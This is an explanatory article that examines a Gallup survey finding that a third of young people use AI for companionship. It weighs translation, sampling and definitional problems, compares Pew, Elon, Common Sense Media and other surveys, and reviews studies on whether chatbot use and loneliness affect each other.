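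Almost half of Australian companionship users gave AI the top rating, while 41% of respondents gave that rating to their in-person friendship. These figures could be misread as showing that young Australians prefer chatbots to their friends, but the AI figure covers only people who use AI for companionship.

The researchers urge caution here because people rate chatbots and friends against what they expect of each, and those expectations can differ widely. Someone who expects little from a chatbot may rate it highly for replying kindly at two in the morning. The same person may give a close friend a medium rating for forgetting a birthday, but would still call that friend in an emergency.

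The comparison also mixes countries. The 41% comes from the median country, whereas Gault picks out Australia for its high AI ratings. A fair test would use Australian ratings for both AI and in-person friends. The two groups of raters also differ, because nearly everyone has an in-person friend to rate, but only people who chose to try AI companionship could rate it. People who dislike the idea of talking to a machine rarely start, so the AI ratings mostly leave out their opinion.

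### What else could explain the gaps between countries?

Differences between countries' answers may be due to the questionnaire's translation as much as to young people's lives. "Once a day or more" means nearly the same thing in every language, so the figures for daily use are probably the easiest to compare. "Companionship" is harder to translate, and "high quality" is even vaguer when it describes a relationship. A translator has to choose between words that suggest closeness, usefulness or a good standard, and each would lead people to rate a chatbot on something different.

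Even a question that seems simple can mean different things in different countries. In an article about loneliness around the world, the consumer-trends firm TrendWatching quotes Gallup's warning that people in some countries may have been reporting time "physically, rather than emotionally, alone". If so, someone who had spent a contented afternoon alone could have counted as lonely. People could misunderstand a question about AI companionship in a similar way.

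People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Some readily choose the top or bottom option, while others prefer the middle, out of modesty or because they reserve "high" for something exceptional. With only three options, a small difference in this habit can move many people from "high" to "medium".

The survey allows a partial check on this because the same respondents also rated their human friendships. If young Poles gave few high ratings to in-person friends as well, the 12% would reflect how Poles answer such questions as much as their view of AI. If they rated their human friends as highly as Australians did, a real difference in how the two groups see AI would be more likely. People may still rate friends more generously than machines, but this check would be more informative than comparing the AI ratings alone.

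How the pollsters reached people could also matter. An online panel with many keen users of new technology would probably raise both a country's companionship rate and its ratings of AI, while embarrassment in front of an interviewer would lower them. Either Australia or Poland could be one of the two countries with face-to-face interviews.

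## Are young people who use AI for companionship lonelier?

On average they are, but press accounts don't give the size of the difference. Gault writes that people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and Antipov writes that they more often reported feeling socially isolated. Neither gives the wording of the loneliness question or any factors the researchers adjusted for. If they didn't adjust for any, the gap could partly reflect differences in home life.

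Even if young people who use AI for companionship were clearly more likely to be lonely, many of them would not be. Of every 1,000 young people, 330 have used AI for companionship. If 30% of these users and 20% of everyone else were lonely, 99 users and 134 of the other 670 would be lonely. Users would be one and a half times as likely to be lonely, but 70% of them would not be, and most lonely young people would never have used AI for companionship. A parent who knew only that a teenager had used AI for companionship would know little about whether the teenager was lonely.

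Gault quotes the researchers as writing that their findings "cannot determine" what explains the link. Loneliness may lead young people to use AI for companionship, AI companionship may affect their social lives, or other circumstances may explain both.

### Phones, friends and home life

The survey has more detailed figures for digital attachment, its index of heavy phone use. Among respondents with very high digital attachment, 42% reported marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low attachment, according to Век. For symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression, the figures were 51% and 23%. These groups are at opposite ends of the index, so the differences between more typical young people are probably smaller.

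Digital attachment could explain part of the link between AI companionship and loneliness. If very attached young people are more likely to try a chatbot for company, companionship users will be lonelier on average even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. In a simplified population where everyone is at one end of the index or the other,

gap in loneliness (points) = (42 − 20) × difference in the share with very high attachment

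If, to take invented figures, 40% of companionship users and 20% of everyone else had very high attachment, the gap would be 22 × 0.20, or 4.4 points. Attachment may also be partly a result of AI use, because the index counts going online in bed, and chatting to a bot in bed every night could raise a person's score.

Respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but the same pattern did not hold for online-only friendships. High loneliness was also more common among those who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends than among those who often talked with family or in-person friends. Young people with online-only friends are more likely to have used AI for companionship, so some of the loneliness among companionship users may have more to do with their friendships than with chatbots.

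About six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely, so some lonely young people presumably open a chatbot too. Those who scrolled when lonely found it about as helpful as others found time with friends, but scrolling through short videos was linked to lower life evaluations. How helpful an activity feels in the moment may therefore be a poor guide to whether it helps over months.

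Home life is an obvious possible cause of both loneliness and AI use, because life evaluation differs by 3.4 points between young people with the best and worst home circumstances. That gap can't be compared directly with the 22-point gap in loneliness. A teenager who fights with a parent every evening may feel alone and also prefer to confide in an AI that won't repeat what they say. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* also reports that young people who took part in weekly in-person group activities tended to have higher wellbeing, and a teenager who has no such activities may have more empty evenings.

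### What would each explanation predict?

Researchers can test the explanations by questioning the same people repeatedly to see which change comes first, or by running an experiment that changes how much people use AI.

| Explanation | What repeated surveys would show | What an experiment would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people seek out AI | Loneliness rises first, then companionship use | Making people lonelier increases companionship use |
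| AI companionship reduces contact with people | Companionship use rises first, then contact falls and loneliness rises | Taking away companionship use increases contact and reduces loneliness |
| Another circumstance affects both | Both change after the circumstance does, and the link weakens among people in similar circumstances | Changing AI use alone leaves loneliness the same |

The Gallup survey questioned each person only once, so even knowing how often respondents used AI for companionship would do little to show whether chatbots make people lonelier. If the heaviest users were the loneliest, chatbots might have made them lonelier, or the loneliest people might have turned to chatbots most.

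Adjusting for other factors can also mislead. Suppose chatbots make people lonelier by taking up time they used to spend with friends. A researcher who compared only people who see their friends equally often might find no link and wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. Adjusting for circumstances that came before the AI use, such as family income in childhood, avoids this problem.

More than one explanation may be true, even for the same person. A student who feels lonely after moving away from home might start talking to a chatbot, and then turn down an invitation because an evening with the chatbot is easier.

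### Following people for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested whether using AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts that use. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. Each time, they asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months, which included advice on life decisions as well as conversation and companionship. In a PsyPost article, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that between 26% and 30% had done so at any given survey.

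People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated later. Folk explained in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that both effects were small and similar in size. Folk cautioned against calling this a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could have led to both.

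The finding about isolation came from a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. However, the participants were 40 years old on average, and teenagers may respond differently.

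For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up heavier social use had lower wellbeing at the second survey than those who used the chatbots less, even after the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the first.

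The researchers attribute this link mainly to less time spent with people in person, but by their own estimates, that accounts for less than a third of it. They measured the links in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between a typical person's score and the average. Companionship use had a link of −0.14 with time in person, which in turn had a link of about 0.14 with wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the overall link that runs through time in person, about −0.02. The remaining direct link was −0.05, though that figure could be due to chance.

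Zhang and colleagues also measured in-person time only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing and current chatbot use, so they can't tell whether participants saw fewer people because they used chatbots or used chatbots because they saw fewer people. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. The researchers corrected for measured differences between those who returned and those who didn't, but unmeasured differences may remain.

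### Can a chatbot make someone less lonely?

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia in Canada. The researchers randomly assigned each student to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a first-year student they didn't know, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire that covers feelings such as being left out, before the experiment and on day 15.

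Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot, according to 404 Media. It also fell by about 2% among those who kept a journal, so the fall in the chatbot group isn't clear evidence that the chatbot reduced loneliness. The percentages are changes in the questionnaire score, not in the number of lonely students.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it.

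Of these studies, this experiment had the participants closest in age to the young people in the Gallup survey, because most first-semester students are about 18. But the human partner had an advantage that no chatbot could match, since two new students can meet in person and become friends. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 much less capable than the chatbots available during Gallup's fieldwork. A better model might hold a more interesting conversation.

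*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a similar result from a longer experiment, in which researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Compared with the games, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on participants' relationships with other people. This is evidence against both a large harm and a large benefit, at least over three weeks.

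In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another of their studies, an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. Feeling heard by the chatbot helped explain the relief, and people underestimated how much better they would feel.

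Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, asked 176 South Korean students to use Luda Lee, a chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student, for four weeks. Their average score on the UCLA loneliness scale fell about 6%, from 27.97 to 26.39. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the score would have fallen without the chatbot. The participants began with a higher average score than the 21.46 typical of Korean university students, and people who volunteer when they are unusually lonely often feel somewhat better a month later whatever they do (regression to the mean).

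### Why the experiments disagree

The timing of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a student has a loneliness score of 50 each evening, chats with a bot, and drops to 45 for an hour. By the next evening the score is back to 50. A researcher who asks just before and just after each chat will find relief every time, while one who compares the first day with the fifteenth will find no change. Both would be right, because the first measured the immediate effect and the second measured the lasting one. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot, but doubted that this would last.

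The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. It may reduce loneliness more than a video but less than a fellow student. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and whether the topics were personal. These differences had no significant effect on loneliness. Everyone had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether having one is better than having none. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier, but they chose how much to use it, so this result, like Gallup's, can't show whether chatbot use caused the loneliness.

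The effect may also depend on how many other people someone can talk to. Dunn, the senior researcher on the Canadian experiment, notes that university students have many chances to socialise and that AI companions might help more isolated people, such as elderly adults. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. People often seek support because they are already unhappy, though, so an experiment with isolated participants would be a better test of Dunn's suggestion.

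### What happens when people stop using AI?

Zhao and colleagues tested the opposite change in an experiment with ChatGPT users. Loneliness fell more among those who gave up AI assistants for fourteen days than among those who gave them up for one day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). β is the difference between the two groups' average changes, in standard deviations. The p-value means that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the longer break had no effect.

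A tenth of a standard deviation is small. If two groups' scores follow a bell curve and their averages differ by that much, a random person from the less lonely group has about a 53% chance of being less lonely than a random person from the other group. With no difference, the chance would be 50%. But the effect was still there two weeks after the break ended, when the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

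More contact with people may explain part of the fall in loneliness. Participants who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, although the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. In written answers, about 42% of the two-week group described better social interactions, a similar share reported little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. Participants' emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

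The fall in loneliness after people stopped using AI was unrelated to how much they had used it each day, but it was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. If time with AI simply replaced time with people, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most from stopping. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day.

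About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the final survey. This could distort the comparison if different kinds of people left each group, but the researchers found effects of similar size when they corrected for it. Participants also knew how long their break was. All of them had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may have been less attached to it than other regular users.

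The experiment was mostly about practical uses of AI, and a fifth of participants had never used it socially, so it did not directly test companionship. But it suggests another reason companionship users might be lonelier. They are more likely than other young people to use AI every day, and daily use may slightly increase loneliness whatever the conversations are about.

This effect, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations, is probably too small to explain a large gap. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the shift would raise the share of lonely people from 20% to about 23%. Even if every companionship user experienced it and nobody else did, the gap would be only about 3 points. If the gap in Gallup's full report is much larger, most of it must come from something else, such as difficulties at home or lonely young people seeking out chatbots.

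## Do other surveys also find about a third?

Several surveys of young people have produced figures near a third, but most counted something other than companionship use. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked explicitly about companionship, 7% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they use chatbots for it, compared with 26% of Americans aged 15 to 22 in the Gallup survey.

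In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 8% of chatbot users, or 4% of all adults, said they use chatbots "for companionship" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the results by age. Pew has also surveyed teenagers, and *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 16% of U.S. teens use AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

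Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center classified 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May 2026. These people had used AI in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, from amusing themselves to romantic chat.

The Digital Wellness Lab, Gallup's partner, ran its own survey of teenagers in late 2025. Bickham and colleagues asked roughly 3,000 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 how often they used chatbots to "socialize", and gave interacting for companionship as an example.

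Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* by Robb and Mann, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. A third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, romance or practising conversation.

Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, published a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries in September 2026. More than a third said they have an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said they could open up to it more easily than to some friends or family members.

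| Survey | Population | Dates | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | May–August 2026 | Online volunteers in 14 countries, face-to-face in two | Used AI for companionship, probably ever | 33% (US: 26%) |
| Pew, adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | US adults | February 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | "Ever use" chatbots for companionship | 4% (ages 18–29: 7%) |
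| Pew, teenagers (Silberling) | US teenagers | Published February 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | Use AI for casual conversation | 16% |
| Elon (Imagining the Digital Future Center) | US adult internet users | May 2026 | Online panel | Any of seven purposes in the past six months | 27% (ages 18–29: 36%) |
| Digital Wellness Lab (Bickham and colleagues) | Chatbot users aged 13–17 | November–December 2025 | Online panel | Socialise with chatbots often or almost always | Brazil 34%, US 31%, France 14% |
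| Common Sense Media | US, ages 13–17 | Spring 2025 | Designed to be nationally representative | Ever used an AI companion; used one for social purposes | 72%; 33% |
| Young Life (Crossmap News) | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Published September 2026 | Unclear | Have an AI companion | More than a third |

### How the definition changes the result

Survey results depend heavily on what counts as companionship, as Gallup's own figures show. In the median country, 33% of respondents had used AI for companionship and 68% had asked it for advice. Counting both uses as companionship would raise Gallup's figure to at least 68%, close to Common Sense Media's 72%, which also covers a wide range of behaviour. Fewer than half of the teenagers in that 72% had used an AI companion for social purposes.

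Two-thirds of Elon's companion users had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% had asked it for advice on personal matters, and 20% had used it for companionship when they felt lonely. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a funny poem could count as a companion user. But Elon University's announcement applied the phrase "significant emotional or social" to the whole 27%, which is too strong for people who used AI only for entertainment.

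The researchers asked these companion users many further questions, and the answers show what narrower definitions would have produced. The right-hand column below shows each share multiplied by 27%.

| Definition | Share of companion users | Share of adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any of the seven purposes | 100% | 27% |
| Agree that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone" | 38% | 10% |
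| Consider their chatbot a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Have used AI when lonely or depressed | 23% | 6% |
| Used AI for companionship when lonely, past six months | 20% | 5% |

Three of these rows are about loneliness, and the highest of their figures is nearly twice the lowest. The 38% agreed with a statement the researchers had written, and people tend to agree with a statement more readily than they pick the same thing from a list. So two surveys could differ by a factor of two even if both set out to measure the use of AI as company for lonely people.

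Headlines can blur the definitions further. YPulse's *Gen Z’s loneliness crisis is driving many to lean on AI chatbots* (2026) mentions companionship in its full headline, but reports that 39% of 11- to 18-year-olds in England had used chatbots for "support". That could mean company, but it could also mean help with exam nerves.

### Why is Pew's figure so much lower?

Pew's 7% comes from 723 people aged 18 to 29, so the margin of error is about 2 points. Chance can't explain the 19-point gap between Pew and Gallup.

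The difference in age ranges isn't enough to explain the gap either. Suppose the 7% of 18- to 29-year-olds in Pew's survey who used chatbots for companionship were all 22 or younger. The rate among 18- to 22-year-olds would then be about 17%. For the whole group aged 15 to 22 to reach 26%, the rate among 15- to 17-year-olds would have to be 41%. That is hard to believe, since only 16% of teenagers in Pew's separate survey of that group used AI even for casual conversation.

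Pew also asked the companionship question only of people who currently use chatbots, so it missed anyone who tried one for company and then stopped using chatbots. At least six in ten adults under 50 use them. If the same is true of adults under 30, about 12% of chatbot users that age use them for companionship. Even if 12% of non-users that age had once done so too, the total would be 12% of adults under 30, less than half of Gallup's figure.

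The time frame probably matters more. Pew asked "Do you ever use" chatbots for companionship, and someone who tried it twice in 2024 could reasonably answer no. Gallup's question seems to have covered any past use. If this difference explained the whole gap, only about one in four young Americans who had tried AI for companionship would still say they use it that way. That is plausible for a novelty, but nobody has tested it by asking the same people both questions.

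The samples also differ in that Pew's panel consists of "randomly selected U.S. adults" (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026), while Gallup's American respondents were probably online volunteers. Gallup's American sample doesn't seem to overrepresent AI enthusiasts, though volunteers might be unusually keen on AI. Only 20% of the young Americans in it used AI daily, while 24% of all adults in Pew's sample used chatbots daily.

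Careless answers are a different problem. Some people on paid panels click "yes" to everything to finish quickly, which inflates rare behaviours most. If the true rate were 13% and 15% of respondents said yes regardless, the measured rate would be 26%. They would barely change a high figure, such as the 82% who had looked up information. Pollsters try to catch such respondents. Bickham and colleagues, for example, disqualified teenagers who failed attention checks and screened out answers that were suspiciously fast or patterned.

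Elon's results suggest that an online panel need not give a much higher figure than a random one. Elon's 5% for companionship when lonely is close to Pew's 4% for all adults. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, Elon found that 36% were companion users. If a fifth of them turn to AI when lonely, the same share as among older companion users, that is 7% of the age group, which matches Pew's figure. The match may be partly luck, because Elon's item mentions loneliness and Pew's doesn't.

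Pew's survey is the best available check on Gallup's American figure, and it doesn't confirm it. Pew's 7% is the better starting point for estimating how many young Americans currently use chatbots for companionship. Gallup's 26% makes more sense as an estimate of how many have ever tried it, and it may be too high even for that.

### Age and country

Pew and Elon agree about how use varies with age, despite their different definitions.

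| Age | Pew: companionship | Elon: any of seven purposes |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 7% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 6% | 38% |
| 50–64 | 2% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 1% | 14% |

People under 50 are far more likely than older people to use AI socially, but those in their twenties hardly differ from those in their thirties and forties. A figure for all adults therefore understates use among young adults, by 3 points in Pew's survey and 9 in Elon's. In Pew's surveys, teenagers were less likely than adults under 30 to use chatbots for emotional support or advice (12% compared with 20%).

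The Digital Wellness Lab's survey is the best guide to differences between countries, because teenagers of the same ages in Brazil, the United States and France answered the same questions. The gap between Brazil (34%) and the United States (31%) is small enough to be due to chance, but France was far lower, at 14%. The median of the three is 31%, but replacing Brazil with a second country like France would lower it to 14%. Gallup's 33% and Young Life's "more than a third" also depend on which countries the researchers chose.

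Some of the differences between countries may come from the survey panels. Of the Brazilian teenagers surveyed, 56% attended private schools and 58% lived in major capitals, so they were better off and more urban than Brazilian teenagers in general. The survey company also told the researchers that it recruits differently in each market, with American panellists more often finding surveys through web portals and Brazilian and French panellists more often receiving a direct invitation.

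Attitudes also vary by country. In a survey by the pollster YouGov and the media company Star X Gen, 24% of respondents in Japan said AI companions could improve personal connection and wellbeing, compared with 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain, according to The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions*. The figure was 50% in Indonesia, which is not among the countries named in coverage of the Gallup survey. These figures measure opinions, not use, but people who expect no benefit from an AI companion are presumably less likely to try one.

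### Does the sponsor matter?

Each organisation wrote its own questions, so the effect of the sponsor can't be separated from the effect of the wording. If Common Sense Media and Pew had asked similar teenagers the same questions, a difference in the results might have pointed to the sponsor.

Sponsors probably influence surveys mainly by affecting what gets counted and which result comes first. Common Sense Media wants stronger protections for children, and 72% makes a more alarming headline than 33%. Young Life's staff and volunteers befriend teenagers, so a finding that young people confide in software supports the case for their work. Neither interest makes the answers false. Even Pew, which takes no policy positions, led its article on the under-30s with the 20% who get emotional support from chatbots and put the 7% at the bottom of a table.

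The Digital Wellness Lab worked on both the Gallup survey and the survey of teenagers in three countries. The two surveys had different respondents, but they are not fully independent, because the lab may have carried over its ideas about what to ask.

### Which surveys support Gallup's figure?

Young Life's survey covered the population most similar to Gallup's, teenagers and young adults in many countries, and its figure is only slightly higher. It should be lower, because fewer people should have an AI companion than have ever used AI for company. Either Young Life's respondents understood "have" loosely, or its sample contained more people who use AI socially.

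The Digital Wellness Lab's figures raise a similar difficulty. Its 31% for the United States counts only frequent use, yet it is higher than Gallup's 26%, which seems to include people who tried AI for companionship once. This is partly because the Lab surveyed only teenagers who had used a chatbot. If 80% of American teenagers have used one, the 31% becomes 25% of all teenagers. Set against Gallup's 26%, that would still leave almost nobody who had used AI for companionship only occasionally, which is hard to believe.

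Teenagers may have understood "socialize" more broadly than companionship, or the panel may have attracted unusually devoted users. Among daily users in the American sample, 46% agreed that they think of their chatbot as a real person. Some may have meant it, but a figure this high also suggests that some respondents agreed with whatever they read.

Common Sense Media's 33% is the same as Gallup's overall figure, but the match means little. Common Sense Media surveyed a younger age group in only one country, where Gallup found 26%, and counted activities, such as practising a conversation, that Gallup's respondents might not have called companionship.

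Together, these surveys make it likely that a substantial minority of young people have used a chatbot socially at some point, but they don't confirm that 33% have used one for companionship.

### Is companionship use growing?

General use of AI is growing. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. The share who use any chatbot rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Between those two surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. Since the new wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot and stopped, the true rise is probably larger.

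*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), another Elon University survey, found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Elon and Pew both found an increase, but their levels are inconsistent, since Elon's weekly users in May outnumber all of Pew's chatbot users in February. A chart combining the two figures would show a 16-point jump in three months, mostly because of the change of pollster.

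The companionship figures can't be read as a trend either, because the surveys asked different questions of different populations. This applies both to the apparent collapse from Common Sense Media's 72% in 2025 to Gallup's 33% in 2026 and to the apparent plateau between the two figures of 33%. Christian Today's *Third of young people now turning to AI for friendship, research finds* describes teenagers as "increasingly turning to AI companions", but a figure from a single year can't show an increase.

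None of the three surveys can show a trend in AI companionship. Pew prints earlier results beside questions it has asked before, and it lists none for its companionship question. Gallup's figure comes from a single round of interviews. About a third of the companion users Elon surveyed said they had been interacting with AI for less than a year, but that figure leaves out everyone who had stopped, and people may have used AI for other things long before they turned to it for company.

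In the Digital Wellness Lab's surveys, the share of American teenagers who found chatbots "creepy" fell from 35% in 2024 to 29% in late 2025. However, the later survey included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, and they are less likely to find chatbots creepy. If discomfort is falling, more teenagers could try a chatbot for company.

Folk and Dunn's year-long study of loneliness comes closest to measuring a trend because it surveyed adults four times. The share who used chatbots socially stayed between 26% and 30%, but young people's use of AI for companionship could still have risen during that year.
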